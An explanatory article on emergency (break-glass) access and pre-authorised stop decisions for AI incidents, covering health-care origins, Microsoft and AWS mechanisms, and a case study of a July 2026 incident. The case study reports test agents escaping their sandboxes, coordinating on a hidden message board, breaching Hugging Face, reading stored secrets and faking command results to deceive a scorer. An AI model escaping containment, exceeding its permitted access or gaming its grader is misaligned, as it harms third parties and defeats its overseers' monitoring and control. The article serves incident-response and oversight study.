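# Emergency access and pre-authorised decisions in AI incident response

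## What emergency access and pre-authorised decisions are

Emergency access is a way to bypass a normal restriction, set up in advance for use when something goes wrong. In computing and in hospitals it is usually called break-glass access, a term that implies that every use is recorded and that the record triggers a review. A pre-authorised decision provides the authority to act. Someone with the power to approve an action does so in advance, so that whoever holds a named role can take it immediately when a stated condition holds. Organisations that run AI systems can use both, because a misbehaving system can keep doing harm while people wait for permission to stop it.

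Suppose a company lets an AI agent (an AI model connected to software tools that let it act) maintain its customer records. At three in the morning, the on-call engineer notices the agent overwriting addresses and payment details that no customer has asked to change. The two managers who normally approve a shutdown are asleep and do not answer their phones. To stop the agent, the engineer needs a working credential, meaning an account or key that can suspend it. She also needs a decision right, meaning that her role carries the recognised authority to suspend it without asking anyone else.

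If she has only the decision right, she can't stop the agent herself, because the software checks permissions rather than job roles. She can only keep phoning while the records change. If she has only the credential, she may well hesitate, because the agent might also handle refunds and she would be shutting down a service on her own judgement, without knowing whether her employer will thank or discipline her. A colleague with the same credential could switch the agent back on, and nobody could say whose decision stood. In either case, an agent that alters one record every two seconds will alter 1,800 during an hour's delay.

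### Access and authority

The rules for American medical software separate the ability to grant emergency access from the decision to use it. ONC, the federal office behind the certification criteria for health records software, requires a product to be able to grant access to an identified set of users during an emergency. It leaves what counts as an emergency, and who may act in one, to the law, the organisation's own policies and the standard of care. A vendor can therefore meet the criterion even if the hospital that buys the product has no rule about using the function.

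For everyday access, *Health Insurance Reform* (US Department of Health and Human Services, Federal Register, 2003) has an organisation authorise a person before setting up their access. An AI team can easily reverse this order, so that the engineers who built the system hold its keys before anyone has decided when they may use them.

An organisation fills that gap by approving a specified action in advance, so that someone in a given role may take it as soon as a stated condition holds. This is a pre-authorised action, and the observable condition is its trigger. In the example, the company might have authorised the on-call engineer in writing to suspend the agent if it changed more than fifty records without a matching customer request. It might also have set a default action, which takes effect if nobody decides within a set time. For instance, the agent could lose its permission to write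 to the database if neither manager answered within ten minutes.

### Why the engineer lacks the permission

Her difficulty results from sound security practice. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the permissions that its tasks require, which limits the damage from mistakes and stolen passwords. Privileged identity management controls who can obtain powerful permissions, for how long and with whose approval. It usually targets standing privileges, which are powerful permissions that are always active for their holders. Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025), in *The Data Enclave Advantage*, point out that such permissions accumulate over the years because granting a new one is easier than revoking an old one. The usual replacement is just-in-time elevation, in which a person requests a powerful permission and automatically loses it after a limited time.

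A weakness of just-in-time elevation is that a request made at night may go to a manager who is asleep. Many organisations would respond by keeping a few powerful accounts permanently active for emergencies. Bistolfi and colleagues, whose white paper promotes their company's own data-access design, call this approach fundamentally flawed and cite a breach at Microsoft. By their own description, though, the attacker got in through an old test account that had gathered privileges over time. The breach is good evidence against forgotten accounts, but it only weakly supports the case against emergency accounts that someone guards and monitors.

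Their alternative is an emergency account with no powers of its own, which can only request temporary ones. Several people must approve the request, the powers expire automatically, and each activation alerts the security team. Expiry and alerts don't delay the engineer. Waiting for several approvals does, and it brings back the original problem unless the company also keeps the approvers on call. *Implement break-glass procedures*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, lists the unavailability of key personnel among the emergencies that justify such access, so the access can hardly depend on those same people. *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (Peisert and Bishop, 2010) describes the underlying trade-off: too little access amounts to a denial of service for people trying to do their jobs, and too much invites breaches.

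How much authority the engineer needs depends on the phase of the incident. *Incident Response*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes a cycle of detection, response and recovery with continuous improvement, and places preparation outside the cycle, in the organisation's wider risk management. For an AI system, it helps to divide the phases into detection, containment, recovery and review. The engineer detects the fault when she notices the changes. She contains it by suspending the agent, which limits further harm but does not necessarily repair what has happened. Recovery may include rollback, the return of a model, its configuration or its data to an earlier recorded state, and it ends with restart approval, the decision that the system may run again. In the post-use review, someone examines whether the engineer respected the conditions and limits of her authority and what should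 change. Delay does the most harm during containment, while much of recovery can wait until the managers wake up, so authority prepared for the night can be much narrower than authority over the whole incident.

### Origins in health care

Health care faced this problem early because refusing access there can injure someone. Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, note that delayed access to health records can directly endanger patients in time-critical situations. When records were on paper, Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues observed in *How to break access control in a controlled manner*, a professional could walk into the medical records room and read anything there, and would be punished only if somebody saw him and found his behaviour suspicious. Electronic records removed this informal access, so hospitals had to build an exception on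 purpose.

US law addresses emergency access in the Security Rule under HIPAA, the health insurance statute that also governs the handling of patient data. While the Department of Health and Human Services was drafting the rule, one commenter argued that emergency access is not a form of access control and belonged in a separate requirement. The department disagreed. It replied in the Federal Register that controls are still necessary in an emergency, such as a disaster that cuts electrical power, although they may be very different from the normal ones, and that organisations should establish the procedures beforehand. The current text, in the eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, requires an emergency access procedure, a unique identifier for each user, and mechanisms that record and examine activity. Encryption of stored data is only "addressable", which lets organisations judge what suits their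 own risks.

The term itself reached health care in a white paper of the following year, the Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee's *Break-Glass* (2004), which came from the trade associations of medical equipment makers in the United States, Europe and Japan. It dealt with operators who cannot get into a medical system because the normal authentication fails. Brucker and Petritsch (2009), in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, derive the name from fire alarms with a glass cover that a person must break, and they summarise the white paper's method in four steps:

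- create the emergency accounts in advance, with time to think about their permissions and audit trails;
- distribute them so that staff can reach them in time, for instance on a printed page or a smart card;
- monitor their use, with regular examination of the audit trail;
- clean up after each use.

Ferreira and colleagues addressed a different problem, in which the login works and the system correctly refuses access. At Hospital S. João in Porto, more than 500 doctors used a shared record system every day, and some results, such as HIV tests, were closed to most of them. In the team's design, the system tells the doctor that she lacks permission, offers to let her break the glass, and freezes until she either declines or accepts and picks a reason. If she accepts, it notifies her superior and logs what she does. The hospital had not fully adopted the policy when they wrote the paper, so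 it is evidence that such a mechanism fits into an existing system, but provides little evidence about whether it restrains misuse. American hospitals now use the term "break the glass" in much the same way. According to the American Medical Association's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, the function requires extra authentication and a specific business reason before a restricted chart opens.

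The night engineer could meet either failure. The company's sign-in service may be down, or it may be working and refuse her.

### Optimistic security

The theory behind these overrides is older than the white paper. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, complained that security systems weigh the risk of granting access but rarely the risk of refusing it. In his example, a user with a deadline arrives early, finds that someone has changed the printer configuration, and cannot find the system administrator. Normally nobody would let her edit the configuration file, but this morning she will miss her deadline if she can't.

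Povey sorted actions into legitimate ones, which the rules allow; dangerous ones, which the rules forbid; and questionable ones, which may be proper but need privileges the user does not normally have. Ordinary systems refuse questionable actions. His approach, which he named "optimistic security" in the title of a companion paper, permits them and checks them afterwards. He required every such action to have a compensating action that returns the data to a valid state. The system must also record everything needed to reconstruct and reverse the action in an append-only log, which users can add to but not alter. He called such an action a partially-formed transaction because the ability to undo it, rather than limits on the action itself, guarantees valid data.

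The scheme assumes that users generally behave well, that they seldom need the exception, and that an administrator can repair the damage. Povey thought it wrong for accounting systems, where the risk of fraud outweighs the convenience, and better suited to time-critical settings such as health care. Health care fits less well than he suggested, because although a compensating action can restore an altered prescription, it cannot make someone forget a diagnosis. When emergency access is used to read a record, the hospital has to rely on deterrence and discipline, which is why the Porto design emphasises warning the doctor and naming her reason.

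Suspending an AI agent fits the assumptions better than either of his examples does. The engineer is a known employee, she should rarely need the power, and the company can usually undo a mistaken suspension by restarting the agent. The agent's own actions fit the assumptions badly, since nobody has grounds to presume that a malfunctioning agent's questionable actions are legitimate.

### Four properties of governable emergency authority

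An organisation can govern this kind of authority if it prepares it in advance, sets limits on it, records each use and reviews it afterwards. Each condition applies separately to the credential and to the decision right, and a company can easily meet it for one but not the other.

| Property | The engineer's credential | Her decision right |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared in advance | The account exists and she has tried it | A written rule names her role and the trigger |
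| Bounded | It reaches this agent only, and expires | It covers suspension, not deletion or restart |
| Recorded | The log ties each command to her | She notes what she saw and when she acted |
| Reviewed | Someone checks the log and renews the credential | Someone else checks whether the trigger had occurred |

Preparation has the longest history of the four, and ONC even suggests a "pre-set" function. Bounds can limit access in several ways, including by time and by content. Rhode Island's rules for the state's shared health records, as RIQI's *Temporary Emergency Access* reports them, do not allow access to outlast the emergency. In Muslim and Grégoire's design, a clinician who overrides a patient's restrictions sees only the parts of the record relevant to the patient's condition, as indicated by live readings such as heart rate and blood oxygen. They tested the design only in simulation,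 with synthetic data.

Records of emergency access need to identify the person who used it. If five engineers share one emergency password, reviewers can see from the log that someone stopped the agent, but not whom to ask about it. Review also depends on someone reading the records. Ferreira and colleagues worried that managers would receive too many notifications and stop checking them, which later hospital audit data can be used to test.

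### What changes with AI systems

A clinician who misuses a hospital override opens charts one at a time, but an agent can send commands as fast as the database accepts them, so the harm may be large by the time a person has read the alert. One model can also run as many agents at once, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. Suspending the copy that the engineer is watching may leave the others running.

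The agent also holds its own credentials, and HIPAA's rule already refers to access rights for "persons or software programs". These credentials make the agent harder to stop. If the engineer ends its process but leaves its database key valid, another copy or a scheduled job can carry on with the same key. Povey described an earlier form of this problem in Unix utilities that let an approved program run with an administrator's powers. The program then has full access to the system, which is still vulnerable if the program behaves unexpectedly or an attacker subverts it through the data it reads. AI agents have both weaknesses to a greater degree, because their behaviour is not written out line by line and a hostile instruction in a customer's email may redirect them.

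AI agents' misbehaviour also doesn't fit neatly into the categories that decide who responds. In the example, no intruder has broken in, and the agent is using permissions that the company gave it. The security team sees a valid account doing things it is allowed to do, while the team responsible for safety and reliability sees a service running normally, with no failed component. Each has some reason to think the incident belongs to the other. When the department explained its 2003 rule, it left each organisation to work out which actions count as a security incident, and a company with AI agents faces the same task with less precedent. The company can spare the engineer an argument over whose incident it is by tying her authority to what she can observe, in this case unexplained changes to records, and leaving the cause for later.

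The largest difference is that most emergency access widens what a person may see or alter, while stopping an AI system mostly narrows what a machine may do. Brucker and Petritsch define this formally. Here *p* ⊑ *q* means that policy *q* allows everything policy *p* allows, and *r* is the normal policy. Their emergency policies are those *p* for which *r* ⊑ *p* and *p* ≠ *r*, so a person in an emergency keeps every normal right and gains some. A request that the normal policy refuses goes through if any active emergency policy allows it. Their closing discussion adds the reverse case for applications that need it, with policies for which *p* ⊑ *r* and *p* ≠ *r*. In that case, a request goes through only if the normal policy allows it and no active emergency policy denies it, so one active denial is enough to stop the agent, whatever its other permissions.

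The hospital has to worry about misuse by curious employees who read a neighbour's file, a harm that nobody can reverse. A company that gives its engineers a stop button has more reason to worry about needless outages, or attackers who provoke a shutdown on purpose. It should also worry about engineers who see the trigger but do nothing because they fear blame. A mistaken stop is usually easier to put right than a mistaken disclosure, which is a reason to give more people the power to suspend than the power to read or edit.

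However, the console that suspends the agent may also let the engineer edit records, and the agent's logs may expose customers' private details to her. A rollback can erase legitimate changes along with the bad ones, and a restart restores the agent's powers. These steps need tighter limits than suspension does. Suspension itself is no longer a low-risk choice where people depend on the system from minute to minute, as they would on an agent that routes emergency calls.

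## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were taking part in internal tests. No customer depended on them, so OpenAI could have stopped the tests without interrupting anyone's service, though it would have lost computing time and test results. Staff noticed the first signs of trouble more than six weeks before the breach, but the tests continued after one investigation and restarted after another.

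The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have, to measure what the models could do without them. It relied instead on isolation, with each agent working alone in a sandbox, a virtual computer with no direct internet connection. The agents got out by exploiting flaws in an internal server that supplied them with software and had internet access. They also left notes for one another on that server.

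About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

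OpenAI set out the sequence of events in a technical report on 26 August 2026, with times in UTC.

| Date | The agents | OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Leave notes on the server and reach the internet | An internal team notices both in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gain administrator powers over the server | On-call staff investigate an alert and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overload the server until it fails | Open a security incident, take the server offline and rebuild it |
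| 7–8 July | Regain internet access and start a new message board | Resume the evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Break into Hugging Face | No recorded response |
| 19 July | Take control of an OpenAI computing cluster | Receive an alert and begin stopping runs |
| 20–21 July | | Link the agents to the breach, tell Hugging Face, then tell the public |

### The warnings of May and June

The team that noticed the agents in late May had seen unapproved communication and forbidden internet access, the two behaviours that later made the attack possible. OpenAI does not name the team or describe what it did with the observation. The behaviour had appeared during training, so the company could have paused a training run. A smaller step would have been to withdraw the shared credential the agents used to write to the server. OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads in July, after the outage.

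On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI does not say why they gave this advice, who received it or who had the authority to decide. The staff may have taken the scanning for part of the exercise, since a hacking test produces traffic that looks like hacking, but OpenAI does not offer that explanation. They also had incomplete information. Agents had gained administrator powers over the server the day before, but responders did not report evidence of this until 5 July.

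Nothing in OpenAI's account shows that anyone lacked permission to stop the run. The staff considered stopping it and advised against doing so, so an extra emergency credential would probably have changed nothing. A pre-authorised action might have helped if its trigger had been something they had already confirmed, such as agents in separate runs exchanging messages.

OpenAI's account is more damaging on escalation, the passing of a concern to people with wider authority. The company says that when the server failed in early July, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detection and response. Yet on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May.

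OpenAI published a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as the technical report. It mentions the sighting in May but omits the alert of 27 June and the advice to carry on. It also concedes more, saying that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, where the technical report says they "could have".

### The repair and the restart

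The response to the outage was much firmer, and someone clearly had the authority to stop things that weekend. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator-level account, took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They blocked the known route to administrator powers, limited the requests that agents could make, and reported the flaw to the server software's developer. METR adds that OpenAI paused some evaluations while it investigated.

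The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and evaluations resumed the next day. By 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents had reached an outside website again. The earliest runs that METR examined had started about three hours earlier.

Rebuilding the server erased the agents' notes, but the research model kept whatever it had learned from training while the message board and internet access existed. OpenAI's later review found that probing of the surrounding infrastructure had increased over one of the training runs that produced the model. An approver who asked whether the team had closed the known holes would have been told yes, but would have needed to know about the message board to ask whether the same agents would look for new ones.

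Another possible clue was three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server, which OpenAI lists for 6 July. The failures could have been taken as evidence that the repair worked, but if agents made the attempts, they were also evidence that the agents were still trying. OpenAI does not say whether anyone saw the attempts before the restart.

METR writes that OpenAI "gave approval" to restart on 7 July, but neither company names the approver's role or the conditions of the approval. The approver may have had the authority to decide, but OpenAI gave approval too early, before it understood what the agents had been doing, as it now acknowledges.

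### The breach and the alert of 19 July

Between 8 and 19 July, nobody at OpenAI noticed what the agents were doing, so it seems nobody decided to let them continue. The company already used chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI, these covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations.

The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July and ran their own commands there at 16:07. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several clusters. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the main coordinators of the attack, simultaneously stopped running. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them but could not establish which one. OpenAI's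 timeline lists no stop at that time, so there is no basis for crediting its responders. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, in the first recorded deliberate containment of the breach.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

The alert that finally led to a stop concerned OpenAI's own systems. It came at 12:03 on 19 July, which was 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company is based. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came at weekends, though OpenAI does not suggest that this affected its response.

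Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account. Three minutes before the stops began, one agent solved the hacking challenge OpenAI had given it.

OpenAI does not say how much of that delay was spent diagnosing the problem, getting a decision or carrying it out. Some evidence suggests that carrying it out was hard. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs on 20 July, but its staff did not report until 23 July that all workloads using the research model's family had been shut down, and they found another copy on 29 July. The company is now building tools to halt evaluations by type. None of this shows that responders were waiting for permission.

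They linked the incident to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found its credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that it had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

### What METR and Redwood found

The outside investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

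The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they had found a method of producing the answers without solving them. After reading a paper about the test, they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so METR concludes that they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Responders who tried to predict the agents' behaviour from the test's actual rules would have had little reason to expect an attack on another company.

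The first agent on the main board had a limited budget left and passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer went on to organise hundreds of other agents, so stopping the first agent after the handover would not have stopped the project. The agents' own restraint was a poor safeguard. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part, but such doubts very rarely changed what the agents did.

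The investigators also found false command results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed. The agents had inserted them in small experiments meant to develop a way to deceive the scorer. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read a different record from the one METR received. Which statement is right matters to responders because a transcript may be the only account of what an agent has done.

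METR disclosed several limits on its investigation. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates to examine and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credit. The investigators had so much text to read that they had to delegate much of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Most importantly, the investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. It is good evidence about what the agents did, but the account of what staff knew in May and on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July still comes from OpenAI.

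### The monitoring claim and outside criticism

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim rests on OpenAI's own retrospective test, which was outside METR's remit to check. OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve how well its monitor for reviewing past runs recognises this kind of behaviour, so success on the same incident is less impressive. OpenAI does not say whether the deployed monitor is the same version, or how many false alarms it raises. A more convincing improvement is that OpenAI now requires monitoring more widely, for all tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

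Even if staff had been paged, they would still have had to respond. The alert of 27 June reached people two weeks before the breach, and they let the run continue. OpenAI has since told responders to pause serious cases that they cannot dismiss within 30 minutes, and it plans to specify who may stop a run or approve its restart. It also paused some training while it strengthened its controls.

Press criticism has focused on detection. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged OpenAI's monitoring inadequate and stressed that the company did not know about the breach until a week later. She also objected that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt given to the agents and contains less technical evidence than Hugging Face's. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI both missed warning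 signs and failed to act on them. This account fits the record better, because a failure of detection alone cannot explain the events of 27 June.

By OpenAI's timeline, it told Hugging Face on the day it found the link, so most of the ten-day delay came from OpenAI not knowing about it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, could give the impression that OpenAI withheld the news. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement publicly on 21 July. The criticism that OpenAI disclosed too slowly is stronger for the period after that announcement. When Hugging Face published a 23-page report on 29 July, OpenAI added only seven bullet points to its announcement, and Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure from security researchers and executives to release more.

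The full technical report came four weeks later. OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs, and it had not published who made the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, or why.

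## Preparing emergency credentials

The night engineer's everyday account can't suspend the agent, a problem OpenAI's responders apparently didn't have. Her company can give her that power through just-in-time elevation, which should cover most nights, and a separate emergency account for nights when elevation is broken. *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), likewise recommends temporary elevation for most incident response and break-glass access for when an attack, a misconfiguration or a human error has disabled the normal sign-in system.

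### A just-in-time elevation, step by step

Many companies use Microsoft Entra ID to sign in their staff and manage what each person may do. Its Privileged Identity Management feature, usually shortened to PIM, grants temporary powers in seven steps:

1. An administrator makes the engineer eligible for a role. As Microsoft's *Lab 26*, a training exercise, explains, an eligible person must do something before the role's powers switch on, whereas an active assignment leaves them on all the time.
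2. During the incident, she requests activation, gives a reason and says how long she needs. The company sets the maximum, between one and 24 hours.
3. She proves her identity with a second factor, such as a security key or a phone app.
4. If the role requires approval, PIM emails the approvers. The first to respond settles the request, and nobody can approve their own.
5. Entra adds the role to her account within seconds.
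6. When the time runs out, Entra removes the role, again within seconds. She can also give it up early, though not in the first five minutes.
7. An administrator who thinks she shouldn't have the role can revoke it at any point.

Approval is the slowest step. Microsoft gives approvers 24 hours to respond, and customers can't change that limit. If nobody responds in time, the request is in effect refused, and the engineer has to submit a new one. An agent that alters one record every two seconds would alter 43,200 records in those 24 hours.

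The company can switch approval off, but Microsoft attaches these settings to the role, so they apply to everyone who holds it. If on-call staff should be able to suspend agents without approval, they need a separate role. Otherwise the company must either delay them or waive approval for everything else the role allows.

The identity check can be weaker than it looks, because someone who passed a multifactor check earlier in the session may not face another at activation. A company can require a fresh check, but for the next ten minutes the same person can activate more roles without repeating it. The reason field is an even weaker barrier. PIM can require a support ticket number but doesn't check it against any ticketing system, so the field mainly helps whoever reviews the request later.

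Entra removes an expired role within seconds, but the change can take longer to reach an application. Microsoft warns that an application may cache outdated information about someone's role. An engineer who activates her role might therefore be unable to open the agent console until she signs out and back in. The console might also let someone in after their role has expired. A company can only find out which applications do this by testing the ones its responders will use.

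### The account for when elevation fails

All seven steps work only if Entra can recognise the engineer, her second factor works and, if the role needs approval, an approver exists. Microsoft lists ways this can fail. A mobile network failure can block the calls and texts that staff use as their second factor. Many companies have their own identity provider, a system that confirms their staff's identities to outside services, and staff who depend on it cannot sign in when it goes down. The last person with full administrative powers may also have left the company.

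Microsoft therefore advises organisations to keep at least two emergency accounts. These exist only in Microsoft's cloud, so they don't rely on the organisation's own identity provider. They permanently hold the Global Administrator role, which controls almost the whole directory. Each uses a hardware passkey or a certificate, and the method should differ from the one administrators use every day. The keys belong in fireproof safes in separate places.

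The accounts are also exempt from Conditional Access policies that could block them. These policies let a company refuse sign-ins that don't meet certain conditions, such as coming from an approved device, and one badly written policy can lock out every administrator.

Microsoft used to advise exempting emergency accounts from multifactor authentication in case the phone network or authentication service failed. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*, a workshop guide, still recommends this for at least one account. Practical 365, a site for administrators of Microsoft systems, describes the exemption as early advice that Microsoft's multifactor requirement has superseded. Requiring multifactor authentication is better, because a hardware key works without the phone network and doesn't leave the account protected only by a password.

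AWS has a design with less standing access. A company using it creates an emergency role in advance and links it to a group in its identity provider, but leaves the group empty. If the normal sign-in service fails, someone adds trusted staff to the group so they can use the role. Until then, stealing one of their passwords does not give a thief emergency access. However, someone who can edit the group must be available during the emergency. For break-glass roles and users more generally, AWS recommends hardware-based multifactor authentication and an alarm on any use, much as Microsoft does.

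Keeping emergency credentials in a safe suits office staff better than on-call engineers. If an engineer has to drive for 40 minutes to reach the key, the agent alters another 1,200 records in that time. Microsoft's alternative is to give each administrator an individual emergency account, which works remotely and shows who used it. Shared accounts are simpler to manage, but the company then needs another record of who opened the safe.

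Microsoft recommends that companies test emergency accounts at least every 90 days and whenever relevant staff change. The test covers the sign-in, an administrative task and the alert. The workshop guide also tells companies to replace the credentials every 90 days, while the main guidance says that they must not expire. Companies can follow both if a person replaces the credentials deliberately and no automatic clean-up disables them for lack of use.

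After the outage, someone has to close the emergency route. AWS's *Return to normal operations* has administrators confirm that the normal service works, ask emergency users to sign out, and then disable the emergency connection, preferably after working hours. If the service recovers in the morning, the route could therefore stay open all day, and the company should monitor it until it is closed.

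### Circular dependence

An emergency route is circular if it relies on the system whose failure it should survive. In PIM, for example, three settings that look harmless individually can together lock a company out of its own administration. Suppose a company follows the principle of least privilege and makes all its top administrators eligible, with none active. It also requires approval for activation but names no approvers. PIM then falls back on active top administrators as approvers, and since there are none, nobody can approve an activation.

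Microsoft adds that the same thing happens if the company named approvers but has since removed them all from the directory, as it might after a round of departures. A permanently active emergency account avoids this problem because its holder needs nobody's approval.

An emergency sign-in route that avoids one dependency often still relies on another. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* tells companies to design a process for each way sign-in can fail. For example, direct federation lets staff reach AWS through the company's identity provider without using IAM Identity Center, AWS's central sign-in service, but AWS points out that this still fails if the identity provider is down. Clusters on AWS's managed version of Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines, have a route that works during such an outage. AWS checks a signed request against a list of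 permitted callers stored on the machines that control the cluster, without consulting an outside directory.

| Emergency route | Works without | Still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's emergency account | The company's identity provider, staff phones, PIM approvers | Entra itself and the stored key |
| AWS direct federation | IAM Identity Center | The company's identity provider and AWS's permission service |
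| AWS route into a Kubernetes cluster | The company's identity provider | AWS's own credential and cluster services |

The credential can also have less visible dependencies. The engineer's emergency password may be in a password manager that requires her normal sign-in, or the instructions may be on an internal wiki that requires the same login. People can be dependencies too, and AWS's *Break glass access* lists the loss of an entire cloud or identity team among the disasters to plan for. A company can find most of these dependencies by writing down everything and everyone the engineer relies on between receiving the alert and stopping the system.

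Compromise is a harder case than an outage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) observes that a recovery procedure can pass its test while depending on credentials whose compromise would also destroy the recovery path. The test shows that the credentials work, but they would also work for an attacker who stole them.

A second emergency account adds less protection if it shares a dependency with the first. Suppose each of two accounts is unavailable 2% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are unavailable 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02), or about three and a half hours a year. If every failure comes from an identity service that both accounts use, both are unavailable 2% of the time, or about 175 hours a year, the same as with a single account.

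Most pairs fall somewhere in between. If the shared service is down with probability *s*, and each account independently fails for other reasons with probability *r*, both accounts are unavailable with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*r*². If the shared service is down 0.5% of the time and each account is still unavailable 2% of the time overall, *r* is about 1.5% and the accounts fail together about 0.52% of the time. The shared service causes only a quarter of each account's downtime, but joint failure is 13 times as likely as it would be with independent accounts.

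Even these averages overstate how available the emergency account will be in a circular design, where it relies on a service that the normal route also uses. The company needs the account only when the normal route has failed. If the shared service caused that failure, the emergency account is always unavailable too, however good its record over the year.

### One approver or two

Requiring a second approver makes misuse harder but slows the response. In Microsoft's PIM, one person can approve an everyday elevation of privileges, and *Lab 26* notes that a company can't require a second approval. For the stored emergency credentials, however, the workshop guide calls for more than one person to authorise access.

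The delay depends on how many approvers there are and how easily the engineer can reach them. If the engineer can reach each of *n* approvers in time with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of reaching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of reaching at least two is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

| Approvers | Chance that each is reachable | One approval obtainable | Two approvals obtainable |
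|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 99.2% | 89.6% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 65.7% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 99.97% | 99.3% |

If each of three approvers has a 0.8 probability of being reachable, requiring two approvals instead of one raises the failure rate from 0.8% to 10.4%. If that probability falls to 0.3, which is a guess for when everyone is asleep and nobody is on call, a two-person rule fails on most nights. With five approvers at 0.8, getting two approvals is about as likely as getting one from three, but more people then have the power to approve.

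Requiring a second approver may prevent less misuse than expected, because the two decisions are often not independent. If each approver would accept a bad request 5% of the time and they judged separately, both would accept it 0.25% of the time. In practice, the second approver often sees that the first has agreed, or hears the same false story, so the real figure could be much closer to 5%.

A company doesn't have to pick one rule for everything. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, propose a score for actions that AI agents want to take on live systems:

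R = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

B is the blast radius, or how many resources and services the action touches. P is the extra privilege the action needs, D is the sensitivity of the data, I is how hard the action is to reverse, and U is the uncertainty in the evidence. The Greek letters are weights, which security engineers tune by replaying past incidents. A higher score leads to stricter checks.

The same sum can be used for a responder's emergency powers. Suspending one agent usually scores low on data and irreversibility, so one person can reasonably do it alone. Deleting an agent's stored data scores higher and can wait for a second person. He and Yu also tie each human approval to one specific action and the evidence for it, so nobody can reuse the approval for something else. A PIM approval is much broader, since it covers anything the role can do until the approval expires.

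### The dispute over permanently active accounts

Bistolfi and colleagues object to permanently active emergency accounts mainly because they can be stolen. A thief who steals an eligible account still has to activate it, but can use a permanently active one immediately. Besides the Microsoft breach, they cite the attacks on customers of the data company Snowflake, in which the attackers used passwords stolen by malware and faced no multifactor check. They also cite the attack on the software company Retool, which they blame on the excessive permanent permissions of a single employee's account.

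As with the Microsoft breach, though, these were not attacks on guarded emergency accounts, and malware that collects passwords cannot take anything from a hardware key locked in a safe.

Defenders reply that just-in-time systems fail too. The workshop guide warns that a company which sets up PIM and Conditional Access without emergency accounts has created a single point of failure. If it fails, the company must ask Microsoft support for help and wait. The PIM lockout is an argument against the proposal from Bistolfi and colleagues, whose emergency accounts can do nothing until several people approve. Those accounts would be unusable if the approval system failed, which is a situation emergency accounts exist to handle. Neither side gives figures for how often the failure it fears happens, so both argue from how failures could occur and from individual cases.

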